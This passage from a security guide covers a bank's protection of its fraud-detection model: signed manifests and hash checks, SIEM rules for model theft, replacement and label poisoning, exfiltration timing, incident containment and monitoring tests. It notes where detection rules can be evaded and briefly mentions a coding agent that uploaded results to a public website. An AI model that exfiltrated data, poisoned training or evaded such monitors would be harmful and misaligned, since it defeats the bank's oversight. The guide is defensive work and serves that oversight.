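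At 06:30, traffic increases and the platform starts another copy. The endpoint downloads the weights and computes the hash 41d7...0c9a, but the signed manifest contains 9f2c...b41e. The endpoint refuses to load the model and sends both hashes to the SIEM. The analyst looks up the last write to the weights file, finds the entry from 02:14, and traces it to the role and, if the bank has linked its records properly, to the notebook and the person's account.

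The replacement went unnoticed for 4 hours and 16 minutes because nothing loaded the file. If the bank had also checked its stored production models every hour on the hour, it would have received the alert at about 03:00.

A different check would fail if the intruder changed more than the weights:

| What the intruder does | Check that fails | What the SIEM receives |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces only the weights | Comparison of hashes | Expected and actual hashes |
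| Also rewrites the manifest | Signature | A manifest that doesn't match its signature |
| Signs the new manifest with another key | List of permitted signers | The unknown signer |
| Restores version 9 with its genuine signature | Expected version | Version 14 expected, version 9 found |
| Deletes the signature | Requirement for a signature | A missing signature |

In Kliukovkin's design, the check runs only once, before the model starts, when the platform sets up the group of containers that serves it. If only the model server crashes and restarts, it rereads the files without a new check, even though another program in the group might have changed them. KServe helps by giving the model server read-only access to the files, but the bank also has to control which other programs run in the group.

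### What passes every check

These checks would not catch the 500 false labels. Suppose the labels enter version 213 of the card payment table, the nightly job trains version 15 of the model on it, and the automated tests find nothing wrong. All the signatures and hashes would still be correct, because the pipeline accurately recorded that it ran approved code on an approved table. The provenance statement becomes useful only once somebody finds the false labels. Maruseac suggests loading such statements into GUAC, an OpenSSF tool that maps how software components depend on each other, to find the production models affected by a bad data set.

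A model that was maliciously changed before signing will also pass the signature check. For example, someone might alter a checkpoint, a saved state from which an unfinished training job can resume. The job would continue from the altered weights, and the platform would sign the result as genuine. Signing each checkpoint and verifying it before the job resumes would catch this, but not malicious code that changes the weights during training. The training platform should keep the signing key where the job can't reach it. Otherwise, the same code could also sign a false record of the training run.

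In the third case, a reviewer who is entitled to sign knowingly approves a model that ignores one merchant's fraud. The bank can require signatures from two people and keep the keys in the approval service so that nobody signs on their own laptop. It can also compare the transparency log with the approval events in the SIEM, since a signature without a matching approval would mean that someone had bypassed the process. If the reviewer follows the process and the second person notices nothing, the log looks normal. It still records who approved the model, which could deter some insiders and would help a later investigation.

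In all three cases, the harm is in the model's behavior, so the bank has to test that behavior. A set of known fraudulent payments, spread over many merchants and stored where the data scientists can't edit it, might reveal that a new version fails to flag fraud at one merchant, but only if the set includes payments to that merchant.

### The cost of checking large models

Hashing takes time because the computer has to read the whole file. Gan and Ghodsi found that hashing GPT2-XL, an 8.6-gigabyte language model with 1.6 billion weights, took up to 26 seconds on an ordinary processor, depending on the hash function. In *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, Spoczynski and Melara (2025) state that hashing a 100-gigabyte model takes several minutes, and estimate that a company checking dozens of large versions a day could spend hours on it.

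Hashing the file while downloading it avoids much of this extra time. Kliukovkin tested a 140-gigabyte file, about the size of a language model with 70 billion weights. Hashing during the download added less than 0.1% to the time, while a separate pass afterwards added 53%, or about 20 minutes. The separate pass was slow partly because the test machine had a fairly slow disk, but the bank still has little reason to hash the file separately.

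Checking a model is harder when it is already cached on the machine. In Kliukovkin's tests, a service with a cached 140-gigabyte file was ready in 11.7 seconds. (The file was mostly random padding around a tiny model, so a real one would take longer to load.) Adding 20 minutes of hashing to each start would cancel the time saved by the cache. A company could check the file just once, when it enters the cache, but it would then depend on permissions to keep the file unchanged, and signing was meant to remove that weakness.

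Gan and Ghodsi hash the model on the GPU as it loads. Their software was up to 269 times faster than hashing on a CPU, although the gain was much smaller with SHA-256, a common hash function that many CPUs have special instructions for. Hashing on the GPU also leaves less opportunity to alter the model between checking and using it. The software supports only NVIDIA GPUs, and the largest model they tested was GPT2-XL, so the results don't show how it performs on a model of 100 gigabytes or more.

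The bank's models are much smaller. If each of its 40 production models is 500 megabytes, hashing one at the slowest speed Gan and Ghodsi measured for GPT2-XL would take about 1.5 seconds, and hashing all 40 after nightly retraining would take about a minute.

Human approval would take far more time. If a reviewer spent ten minutes on each of the 40 new versions, the work would take nearly seven hours every day. The bank will probably let automated tests approve most of them and reserve human review for the fraud model and a few others. The signed approval should record whether a person or a test accepted the version, so that an investigator doesn't assume someone looked at it.

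## Writing detection rules and handling their alerts

The hash check at the endpoint detects a replaced weights file but not most other harms. Someone who copies the weights, mines cryptocurrency on the training machines or relabels payments leaves the approved file unchanged. To detect these harms, the bank needs rules that search its logs for the events each one produces.

### Starting from the harm

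It is better to start by listing the harms the bank wants to prevent and working out which events each harm would produce. A team that starts from its logs tends to write a rule for every entry that looks odd, and much ordinary work on models looks odd.

MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, helps to organise the result. (It is unrelated to Atlas, the framework for signed model records.) ATLAS consists mainly of tactics (the goals an attacker pursues at each stage) and techniques (ways to achieve them). Version 2026.07 of the ATLAS data has 16 tactics. Fourteen correspond to tactics in ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems, so a bank that already sorts its rules by ATT&CK can extend the same list. The other two are AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging, which covers preparing an attack on a particular model. The description of Lateral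 Movement, a tactic added in October 2025, mentions model registries, experiment trackers, notebooks and training pipelines as places an intruder may go next.

| Harm | Events it would leave at the bank | Closest ATLAS tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Model theft | An account lists the models, looks one up, downloads its weights and sends a large file out of the network | Discovery, Collection, Exfiltration |
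| Model replacement | An account looks up where a model is stored and overwrites the file outside the release pipeline | AI Attack Staging, Persistence |
| Data theft | An account reads far more card payments than its work needs, then sends data out | Collection, Exfiltration |
| Misuse of computers | A job arrives from an unfamiliar account or address, keeps the processors busy and contacts an outside machine | Execution, Command and Control |
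| Sabotage of training | Someone changes labels, settings or shared files, or stops colleagues' jobs, and the next model is worse | Persistence, Impact |

The matches to ATLAS tactics are approximate. ATLAS counts poisoned training data and manipulated models as ways to keep a foothold, so they come under Persistence even if the attacker never plans to return. Cryptocurrency mining doesn't fit any tactic well, because Impact covers disrupting or corrupting AI systems and data, and a miner may do neither.

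The catalogue changes quickly. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report that ATLAS now comes out monthly and has gained more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques through their project. Users can also filter techniques by maturity ("Feasible", "Demonstrated" or "Realized"), and a team with little time could start with the "Realized" ones. ATT&CK is also expanding into AI, and MITRE ATT&CK's *Updates* (2026) lists new AI-focused techniques in version 20, released on October 13. The bank should note the catalogue version next to each rule, or the rules' labels will soon be hard to interpret.

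PromptRiskDB, a website that republishes ATLAS records, summarises an ATLAS case study about a Microsoft Azure service. A team researched its target, logged in with a valid account, found the model file and training data, and took both out by conventional means. It then used the stolen model to prepare an attack on the live one. Every step before the last resembles something a data scientist might do. The case is also a reason to watch the fraud endpoint closely after any theft of the fraud model, since the thief may be testing payments on the copy.

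ATLAS has too few case studies to show how likely each attack is. Of the 89 attack scenarios Tidjon and Khomh collected in 2022, only 15 came from ATLAS. Trend Micro counted 31 accepted case studies when ATLAS added one from the company. Trend Micro calls its case study the first to document an attack on AI infrastructure through cloud services and containers. Cunningham and Dotter's project has since contributed more than 20 case studies.

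The catalogue doesn't list which log entries to search for, either. MITRE has a separate catalogue of defences, D3FEND, that links attack techniques to the files, processes and other objects they affect. D3FEND's *AI Artifact Collection*, which covers collecting models and data sets before a theft, has no such links yet, and neither does its *AI Intellectual Property Theft*, so the bank has to connect these techniques to its own logs itself.

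The bank can have a rule in every row of the table and still be poorly protected. *Blog Posts*, from MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, describes a study of 144 Windows detection rules, which found that their ATT&CK labels alone weren't enough to judge how good the coverage was.

### IBM's rules for SageMaker

Most of the rules that Hawkins published for IBM in 2025 look for a combination of events instead of a single one. IBM uses "poisoning" to mean replacing a model's files.

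| Rule | What has to happen | Logs it needs |
|---|---|---|
| SageMaker model theft | One identity at one address produces ListModels, DescribeModel, GetObject and GetBucketVersioning within 24 hours | CloudTrail management events and S3 read events |
| SageMaker model poisoning | The same four events and PutObject, within 24 hours | The same, with S3 write events |
| SageMaker startup script | One identity at one address lists, stops, updates and restarts notebook machines and creates a startup configuration, within 24 hours | CloudTrail management events |
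| Azure model poisoning | Someone reads and writes stored files, and someone reads a model and a data store, in the same subscription and resource group | Storage log and two Azure Machine Learning log categories |
| MLflow | A request contains the name of IBM's testing tool, searches model versions or downloads an artifact | Web server's access log |

In Hawkins's tests, each SageMaker and Azure query found a simulated attack, but Hawkins gives no false alarm rates. Hawkins is also a specialist in attacks, not a detection engineer, according to Hawkins's conference slides. The rules are best treated as drafts.

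In the theft rule, ListModels lists the models, DescribeModel looks one up, GetObject downloads a file from S3, and GetBucketVersioning checks whether a storage bucket keeps old copies of its files. Only GetObject is a data event. If the bank hasn't turned on data events for S3, the rule will run every day without ever matching, and the empty result will look as if no theft has occurred.

As Hawkins describes the rule, the downloaded file doesn't have to belong to the model the account looked up, and the events can occur in any order. A data scientist who browses the models in the morning and reads a table of card payments after lunch has produced three of the four events. The versioning request probably stops the rule from matching nearly everyone, because people seldom need that setting. Storage and backup tools may request it automatically, though, so the bank should count how often this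 happens in a normal week. The versioning request may also be a by-product of the software Hawkins used in the test, in which case some real downloads won't include it.

Shared roles make the rule raise false alerts. If 60 data scientists act under one role and their traffic leaves through one address, the rule treats them as one user. It then raises an alert when one of them lists the models and another reads a file, even though nobody did both. The rule also misses sequences that are split across two identities, as when someone looks up a model on a laptop and a training job downloads it.

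The bank could improve the rule with its inventory. If the SIEM has a table of where each production model's weights are stored, a rule can alert when any identity other than the model's endpoint or the release pipeline downloads those files. That removes the versioning request and most of the irrelevant reads, and it covers an intruder who already knew where the file was.

The poisoning rule has the same weaknesses, because a PutObject call can write any file. A data scientist who triggers the theft rule and saves results to S3 that afternoon also triggers the poisoning rule. Any activity that triggers the poisoning rule must also trigger the theft rule, so the SIEM should merge the two alerts before an analyst sees them.

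The bank would be better served by a simpler rule that alerts on any overwrite of an approved version. If the release pipeline stores every new version in a new place, nobody has a legitimate reason to overwrite an approved one, so the rule should go months without firing. It also needs only one event instead of five. When the intruder replaced the fraud model on October 9, it would have fired over four hours before the hash check did.

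The startup script rule is the easiest to adopt because CloudTrail records all five of its events by default. An administrator who updates the standard startup script takes the same steps as an attacker, so the rule will match every planned update. If the bank makes these changes only through a reviewed pipeline with its own role, a match under a person's name will be rare enough to justify a phone call.

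### IBM's rules for Azure and MLflow

The Azure rule joins entries from three logs when they share a subscription (the account through which a customer pays for Azure services) and a resource group (a folder of related resources within that subscription). A match shows that the events took place in the same resource group, but not that one person caused them.

Suppose all the bank's data scientists work in one resource group, and its logs for one day contain 50 model reads and 200 file writes. Joining on the group alone could produce up to 10,000 combinations. Nearly all would pair one person's read with an unrelated write by somebody else or by the nightly retraining. The bank should add the account and a time limit to the join, if the storage log identifies accounts in the same form as the other two logs.

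The rule can also miss real replacements. Some companies keep their storage in a separate resource group or subscription so that a different team can manage it, and the storage entries would then never match the model entries. The bank can check for this in a few minutes by looking up where its workspace and model files are.

For MLflow, Hawkins provides only three text filters for the access log. One matches the name of IBM's testing tool, and the other two match request paths. They don't count requests, compare times or identify a user. MLflow's own interface and ordinary programs may well use the same paths, so at the bank the two path filters would mostly return routine requests. The filter for the tool's name should cause almost no false alarms, but it detects only that tool.

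The path filters become more useful when the SIEM counts their results. If data scientists usually download artifacts from two or three models a day, an address that searches all 40 production models and downloads from 15 of them within an hour is unusual. The bank still needs its storage rule to cover direct downloads from storage.

### Harms that IBM's rules leave open

Hawkins's slides also list Azure rules for detecting when someone steals, poisons or explores data sets, but the SageMaker rules cover only the three cases above. A company on AWS has to write its own rules to detect data theft. Hawkins and Thompson pass on advice to build alerts for unusual requests to a published model and for changes in its performance.

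Someone can steal a model without downloading its weights. MITRE D3FEND's *Extract AI Model* describes how someone sends a model many queries and uses the answers as labels to train an imitation, which no rule about files can detect. At the bank, only the payment application should call the fraud endpoint, so an alert on any other caller would be reliable and take little effort. If the thief uses the application's own credentials, the bank can compare the number of calls with the number of card payments. If there are 2 million payments and 2.1 million calls in a day, the bank needs to explain the extra 100,000 calls. The most likely explanation is retries after a network fault, which the application's error log should show.

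A fixed limit on file reads works badly for detecting data theft because training jobs differ so much in size. The bank could instead compare the number of files each identity reads with that identity's median over the past 30 days, and alert at ten times the median. A new project would trigger this rule, but only for its first few weeks. The rule needs read events, so it can't detect theft of data whose reads the bank has decided not to log.

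Cryptocurrency mining should show up as work that nobody requested. The scheduler lists which machines have jobs, and GPU measurements show which are busy. A GPU that has been more than 90% busy for an hour on a machine without a job should trigger an alert, unless somebody is using it from a notebook. This rule misses mining inside a job that the scheduler lists. To detect that, the bank needs the log of outgoing connections.

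Detecting sabotage of training requires rules based on what the model does. For the fraud model, a rule could alert when one account changes more than 100 labels for a single merchant from fraudulent to honest within a week. The 500 false labels would trigger it. A legitimate correction after the bank settles a dispute with a merchant would also trigger it, and only someone who knows the case can tell the difference. To use this rule, the bank has to log the merchant and the old and new values for each label change, not just a count of changed rows.

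A similar rule can count how often an account stops other people's jobs, which the intern at ByteDance admitted doing. Platform administrators do this legitimately when machines are full, so the rule should exclude actions taken under the administrator role but still count those that administrators take from their ordinary accounts.

### One theft among 6,250 alerts

Suppose 25 of the bank's 60 data scientists match IBM's theft rule on an average working day. Over 250 working days, that makes 6,250 alerts a year. If one of them is a real theft, each alert has about a 0.016% chance of being the real one. At ten minutes per alert, reviewing them all takes about 1,040 hours a year, more than half of one analyst's time. By the time the theft occurs, the analyst will probably be closing these alerts without reading them.

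The bank can narrow the rule by adding context. If 2% of the alerts come from an address that the person hasn't used before, and half of those involve a production model, about 62 remain, or roughly one every four working days. An analyst could spend an hour on each and still cut the total time by more than 90%.

However, the narrower rule misses a thief who uses the victim's own workstation. This is realistic because in one of Hawkins's simulated attacks, the intruder reached a data scientist's workstation and took the credentials from it. If six in ten thieves came from an unfamiliar address and, independently, eight in ten wanted a production model, the narrower rule would catch 48% of the thefts that the original rule catches, while producing 1% of the alerts.

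A second rule can cover part of the gap by alerting when someone at a familiar address downloads a production model they have never worked on. Of the 6,250 alerts, 6,125 come from familiar addresses, and about 3,060 of those involve production models. If 1% of these concern a model that is new to the person, the second rule adds about 31 alerts, for a total of 93 a year, or fewer than two a week. The rule still misses a thief who takes over the workstation of someone who works on the fraud model. The bank should therefore also raise the priority of any download that follows an EDR alert on the same person's machine.

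All these percentages are invented. The bank can replace them by running the rules on last month's logs, and the result may be quite different. For example, if everyone connects through the same company gateway, no address is unfamiliar, so the first filter removes the theft along with everything else.

The bank could also require approval for access to the weights. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a system in which employees must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval to access model weights. The permission expires after a limited time. If the bank did this for its 40 production models, it could alert on every download without a matching approval, from any address. The data scientists would have to wait for someone to approve each request, so the bank would first have to find out how many of those downloads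 people need.

### How long a stolen model takes to leave

A large model takes time to copy, so the bank may be able to notice the transfer before it ends. A model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), stored at two bytes each, is 140 gigabytes, or 1,120 gigabits. Copying it takes about 19 minutes at 1 gigabit per second and about 31 hours at 10 megabits per second.

| Model | Size | At 1 Gbit/s | At 10 Mbit/s |
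|---|---|---|---|
| The bank's fraud model | 500 MB | 4 seconds | 7 minutes |
| 70 billion parameters | 140 GB | 19 minutes | 31 hours |
| 1 trillion parameters | 2 TB | 4.4 hours | 18.5 days |

These times assume that the thief can use the connection's full bandwidth and doesn't compress the file. Compression would shorten the transfer, so a company should leave a margin when it sets a limit.

The right limit depends on how fast the security team reacts. Suppose a transfer starts at 17:00, and nobody reads the alert and blocks the connection until 09:00 the next morning. To keep a 140-gigabyte model from leaving in those 16 hours, the limit has to be below about 19 megabits per second. If the team could react within an hour, a limit of 311 megabits per second would be low enough, and the company could restrict its ordinary traffic less.

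An alert on transfer volume also helps. If the SIEM alerts when a machine has sent 1 gigabyte to an unapproved destination, a thief limited to 10 megabits per second triggers it after 13 minutes, with 0.7% of the 140-gigabyte model copied. Stealing the fraud model would not trigger this alert, because that model is only half a gigabyte. A speed limit that made copying it take 16 hours would have to be about 69 kilobits per second, which is too slow for almost any work.

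The leading AI companies have described their limits on outbound data in general terms. In May 2025, Anthropic said it had introduced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which limit how fast data can leave the secure environments that hold its model weights, but it gave no figure. It called the control experimental and said it expected to lower the limits over time, until stealing the weights before anyone noticed became very difficult. Its security systems can detect and block unusual traffic. Anthropic also found that setting the limits required it to learn how data was leaving its internal systems, which improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks. It designed this set of protections against criminals, corporate spies and basic insiders, but not against sophisticated insiders or attackers working for states.

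OpenAI says that its research environment blocks outgoing connections by default and allows only the external paths the company has approved. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that OpenAI had also denied internet access by default in its internal systems and physically isolated parts of its infrastructure from outside networks. Anthropic thinks it may eventually have to isolate its model weights in the same way.

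Restricting destinations makes much more sense for the bank than restricting speed, because its models are small. A training job needs to reach the data store, the tracker, the artifact store and perhaps an internal copy of the software libraries. The firewall can refuse everything else and raise an alert for each refusal. Most early alerts will come from libraries checking for updates, and the bank can deal with those one at a time. This policy would have blocked the first attempt by the coding agent that uploaded its results to a public chart-sharing website.

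Approved paths still need monitoring. If the fraud endpoint returns 1 kilobyte for each of 2 million daily payments, it sends 2 gigabytes a day, four times the size of the fraud model. A data limit high enough to allow those responses can't by itself prevent theft of the model's weights. The bank should at least restrict the endpoint to sending data only to the payment application.

### Attack, bug, drift or experiment

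During triage, the analyst has to find out what caused an alert before deciding how to respond. For an alert about a model's behaviour, the cause is usually an attack, a bug, drift or an approved experiment.

Suppose an automated report shows that the fraud model is missing more fraud at one merchant. The model normally flags 32 of that merchant's roughly 40 fraudulent payments a week, but last week it flagged 6.

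| Explanation | What the analyst would expect to find | Who can confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | Changed labels, settings or files without a matching request | A fraud specialist and the owner of the account |
| Bug | A problem that starts with a release or software upgrade and probably affects other merchants | The machine learning engineer |
| Drift | A gradual decline with no change to the model, as criminals adopt new methods | The data scientist |
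| Approved experiment | A record that sends some payments to a trial version | The model's owner |

The quickest test is to run the previous version on the same 40 payments. If version 14 flags 31 of them and version 15 only 6, the payments haven't become harder to judge, so drift is an unlikely explanation and the cause is something that changed between versions. The analyst then compares the provenance records of both versions and finds the same code and settings but a newer version of the card payment table. The log of label changes shows that one account relabelled 500 of this merchant's payments three days before the training run.

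That still doesn't prove an attack. The merchant may have shown that the payments were genuine, or a script may have applied the wrong correction. A fraud specialist can check a random 20 of the 500. If 19 are fraudulent, the labels are wrong, and the analyst has to find out whether someone changed them deliberately.

The analyst should contact the account's owner by phone, because an intruder who controls the account may also be reading its email and chat. If the owner might be responsible, the analyst should talk to the bank's investigations or legal staff first, since a warning would give the owner time to delete evidence. An early accusation can also seriously harm an innocent employee, as the dispute at ByteDance suggests. MITRE CTID has a public collection of techniques used by insiders and planned research in 2026 on the context that separates malicious from harmless uses of ordinary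 actions, such as compressing files. For a download of weights, the relevant context might be whether the person was working on that model, whether a ticket explains the download and where the file went next.

Other teams also need to know about the alert. The fraud department can review payments by hand while the model is unreliable. The privacy team has to judge whether customers' data left the bank, and there may be a legal deadline for reporting it. The platform team can tell the analyst which machines the provider is about to delete. The alert should include these teams' phone numbers and the model owner's name from the inventory.

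An approved experiment is the easiest explanation to confirm if the bank keeps a calendar of experiments that the SIEM can read. Each entry needs an account, a model, an expected action and an end date. The SIEM can then attach the entry to a matching alert, but it shouldn't suppress the alert automatically, because then anyone who can edit the calendar could use it to hide their actions.

### Containing the damage without losing the evidence

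The obvious reactions to a suspected attack, shutting down the machine, deleting the bad model and retraining, can all destroy evidence. Shutting down a notebook's machine erases the kernel's memory, and deleting the model removes the best evidence of what the attacker wanted. Retraining on the same labels may also reproduce the problem.

The bank can avoid most of this by deciding beforehand which steps an analyst on night duty may take alone.

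| Step | What it stops | What it disrupts | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut a suspicious machine off from the network, but keep it running | Further theft or outside control | One notebook or job | Analyst on duty |
| Freeze the registry | New versions, alias changes and deletions | Tonight's releases | Analyst on duty |
| Remove the shared role's permission to write stored models | Further replacement | Jobs that save weights under that role | Analyst on duty |
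| Revoke the shared role | Everything done through it | 60 data scientists and perhaps the retraining of 40 models | Head of the platform team |
| Restore the last verified version | Harm from the live model | Possibly some fraud detection | Owner of the fraud model |

Freezing the registry as a precaution does little harm if the alert turns out to be false, since the 40 production models will only have spent one night on the previous day's versions. The freeze should also cover automatic retraining and the cleanup command that permanently removes deleted runs. If the registry has no setting for this, the platform team can revoke write access for everyone except the people handling the incident.

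Once the registry is frozen, the analyst copies the evidence, including the isolated machine's memory and disk, the suspicious weights file and its hash, the relevant registry entries, and the logs from every system involved. The copies should be kept in storage that the shared role can't access. Nobody should load the weights file except on an isolated machine, because loading it may run code. The bank should suspend automatic log deletion, since an investigation can easily outlast a 90-day limit.

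Whether the analyst should stop the attack or copy the evidence first depends on how soon the harm would occur. If someone is transferring a 140-gigabyte model out of the network at 1 gigabit per second, the analyst has less than 19 minutes and should cut the connection before copying anything. If someone has overwritten a file that no endpoint has loaded yet, the analyst has time to copy the evidence first, provided that the endpoints refuse files with the wrong hash.

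Revoking a role or resetting a password may not stop jobs that are already running in SageMaker Studio, so the analyst has to find and stop them. The analyst should also list everything the account created since the first suspicious event, including access keys, notebooks, startup scripts and scheduled jobs, because any of these could let the intruder back in.

The last verified version is the most recent one with a valid signature and training data that predates the tampering, so it isn't always the previous version. In the case of the false labels, the bank can return to version 14, which was trained on version 212 of the card payment table, from before the labels changed. If the investigation later finds other false labels in version 205 of the table, the bank has to go back further or use a model retrained on corrected data. An old model may miss newer kinds of fraud, so the model's owner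 should make this decision with the fraud department. For a few days, an older model with more manual checks could well be safer than a newer one that hasn't been verified.

The bank restores the model through the normal release service, which records who ordered the rollback and why. Copying the old file over the new one by hand would set off the bank's replacement rule and overwrite the evidence. Before lifting the freeze, the team corrects the labels, retrains the model and tests the new version on payments to the affected merchant.

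When the analyst closes an alert, the SIEM should record the cause and how long it took to find. If 12 of the last 15 theft alerts came from a backup program, the bank can exclude that program from the rule, but only when it uses its own role to copy data from its usual storage areas to its usual destination. Excluding the whole role would also hide anyone who stole the program's credentials. Each exclusion should have an owner and an expiry date, because the program may be gone in a year and the exclusion would still leave a gap in the rule.

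## Testing whether the monitoring is good enough

To test the bank's monitoring, somebody has to do something it should catch and see what happens. The bank's detection rules, log settings and response plan show an auditor what the bank intended, but not whether a rule has stopped matching because a log it needs is off, or whether the analyst on night duty can cut off a machine.

### Five harmless actions

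The test should use a model near the top of the bank's ranking, such as the fraud model. Replacing or retraining the live model would be dangerous, so the bank first sets up a twin with the same kind of storage, pipeline and registry entry. The twin is trained on invented payments and serves no customers. The SIEM has to treat it as a production model, or the production rules won't apply to it.

An authorised team, with written permission from the model's owner and the head of security, then performs five actions.

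| Action | Harmless version |
|---|---|
| Read | Download the twin's weights to a machine that the bank controls, using the shared notebook role |
| Replace | Overwrite the twin's approved weights with an older version of the same model |
| Retrain | Change 500 labels for one invented merchant and let the nightly retraining run |
| Deploy | Point the twin's endpoint at a version that nobody has approved |
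| Move data | Send a file of invented payments from a training machine to an outside server that the bank owns |

A referee who knows the schedule answers five questions about each action:

- Did any system log it?
- Did the SIEM collect the entry within 15 minutes?
- Did a rule alert an analyst?
- Did the analyst understand it well enough to name the account, the model and the change, without help from the testers?
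- Did somebody act on it by taking the step in the response plan?

The questions follow the four kinds of monitoring failure, so the first "no" in a row shows what to repair.

The analysts shouldn't know when the test will happen, because people who expect an alert read it more carefully. The auditor should choose the times, including at least one in the middle of the night. The referee keeps a sealed list of the test's accounts, machines and times. If an analyst reports something that isn't on the list, the bank may have a real intruder. If an analyst is about to revoke the shared role, the referee stops them and records the time of the decision as the time of the action.

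Each time someone tells the auditor that an action reached the SIEM, the auditor should ask to see the original log entry. A dashboard that shows the log source as connected doesn't prove that the action reached the SIEM.

### A sample scorecard

Suppose the bank's first test produces these results:

| Action | Logged | Collected | Alerted on | Understood | Acted on | Time to alert | Time to action |
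|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 22 min | Never |
| Replace | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 6 min | 41 min |
| Retrain | Yes | No | No | No | No | Never | Never |
| Deploy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 9 min | 35 min |
| Move data | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | 190 min | Never |

The bank could report its coverage as 80%, because four of the five actions caused an alert, or as 72%, because 18 of the 25 answers are "yes". The most important figure is 40%, the share of actions that the bank responded to (two of five).

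The median time to detect depends on how the bank treats the retraining, which it missed. Leaving it out gives a median of 15.5 minutes for the other four actions. Counting it as slower than all the others gives 22 minutes. The second method is better, because under the first a bank could improve its median by failing to detect its slowest case. The median time to action is "never", because three of the five actions got no response.

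The failures in these rows also need different repairs. The data store logged the label changes but didn't send them to the SIEM, so the bank needs to connect the two. The analyst who saw the data leave couldn't trace the firewall entry to a training job because identifiers were missing. The analyst who saw the weights being downloaded knew what had happened but couldn't reach anyone with the authority to respond.

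### How fast is fast enough

The bank should set its time limits before the test, or people will be tempted to accept whatever times they measured. The right limit depends on when the harm occurs.

For a replaced weights file, 41 minutes may be fine if the endpoints check hashes before loading. For changed labels, the limit is the start of the next training run. If someone changes them at 16:00 and retraining starts at 01:00, the bank has nine hours.

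No realistic alert is fast enough to stop the theft of a model as small as the fraud model. A 22-minute alert still helps the bank find the thief, but to prevent the theft, the bank should spend its money on restricting access instead of faster detection.

### How a high score can mislead

Some actions are much easier to test than others. Suppose the bank automates the deployment test and runs it every working day for 16 weeks, but tries each of the other actions only five times because people have to perform them.

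| Action | Trials | Detected | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy | 80 | 80 | 100% |
| Replace | 5 | 4 | 80% |
| Read | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| Move data | 5 | 2 | 40% |
| Retrain | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| All trials together | 100 | 89 | 89% |

The bank can truthfully tell its regulator that it detected 89% of simulated attacks. But the average of the five detection rates is only 56%, and the bank has never detected a change to its training labels. It could also raise the 89% by running more deployment tests. An auditor should therefore ask for the detection rate for each action and look at the lowest one first.

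Small samples are another problem. If the bank detects an action in all five trials, its true detection rate could still be as low as about 55%, because a bank with that rate would detect all five about one time in 20. To show with the same confidence that the rate is at least 90%, the bank would need 29 trials without a miss. The trials also have to vary in details such as the file, the time of day and the role used, because repeating the same download under the same conditions mostly shows that one rule works under those conditions.

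A team can also score well by alerting on everything, so the scorecard should include the number of alerts each rule raised in the same month. The testers should also mix in some permitted actions, such as a download by an engineer who works on the model and has a ticket for it. If an analyst escalates both the theft and the permitted download, the test hasn't shown that the analyst can tell them apart.

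A good result for the fraud model doesn't apply to systems that the SIEM doesn't cover. If 30 of the bank's 40 production models send events to the SIEM, the auditor should test one of the other ten next. The bank should also repeat the test after every major platform upgrade.

### What official texts ask for

Auditors usually prefer to measure a company against a published standard. Several standards now cover AI security, but most are unfinished or voluntary.

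The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is adapting SP 800-53, its large catalogue of security controls, to AI through "overlays", which select and adjust controls for one type of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists a concept paper from August 2025 and an outline from January 2026. NIST replaced "AI" in the project's title on October 20, 2026, after an executive order directed federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".

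The outline, NIST (2026), comes closer than the other texts to what the bank needs. It concerns predictive AI, which includes the fraud model, and its proposed monitoring control covers activity involving all the data and algorithms used in training, and everything the model does once deployed. NIST also suggests that organisations consider separate, non-shared identities for training pipelines, which would remove one of the bank's worst problems. NIST may also add controls for event logging, log review and penetration testing.

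The proposed control against data theft is weaker. NIST applies it only to deployment and maintenance, assuming that theft may do less harm during development and that ordinary IT methods may prevent it. That assumption looks doubtful for the fraud model, because a thief could take the finished weights from the artifact store before deployment.

NIST planned to publish the first drafts by the end of June 2026, but its project page still listed none on October 20. It plans to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources. A separate volume will cover companies that develop AI.

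NIST is also writing the *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), which ranks the 106 outcomes in NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework by urgency. The profile gives top priority to producing logs and to monitoring hardware, software and the environments in which AI runs. It puts correlating information from several sources in the third and least urgent group, with the comment that standard cybersecurity practices apply. It makes the same comment about AI activities that a human starts.

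This ranking fits autonomous agents better than the bank's data scientists. When an analyst can't connect a shared role to a person or a file to a model, the failure is in standard practice, so correlation should rank higher at the bank. Megas and colleagues call their priorities subjective and expect organisations to adjust them. In mid-November 2026, the project's renamed page, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed its status as "Reviewing Comments".

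NIST has also started work on how to respond to AI incidents. Its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces a report on a May 2026 meeting of more than 400 participants and lists monitoring and evidence collection among the areas for future work. An auditor can't yet expect a settled standard for either.

The European standards body ETSI published EN 304 223, *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025), in December 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI* describes an earlier version with 13 principles across five phases, from design and development to the end of a system's life. The standard therefore covers stages before deployment as well as the endpoint. iTeh Standards' *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2026), the catalogue entry for Slovenia's adoption, notes that the standard isn't meant for academics who build systems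 only for research and never deploy them. The Estonian entry, EVS's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025), lists no directive or regulation connected to the standard. Following it is voluntary unless a contract or another rule requires it.

techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* explains that the standard builds on a British code of practice and on the Guidelines for Secure AI System Development, which the British and American cybersecurity agencies published with partners from other countries in November 2023. The guidelines are also voluntary. They cover design and development too, but deal with logging and monitoring mainly as tasks for after deployment.

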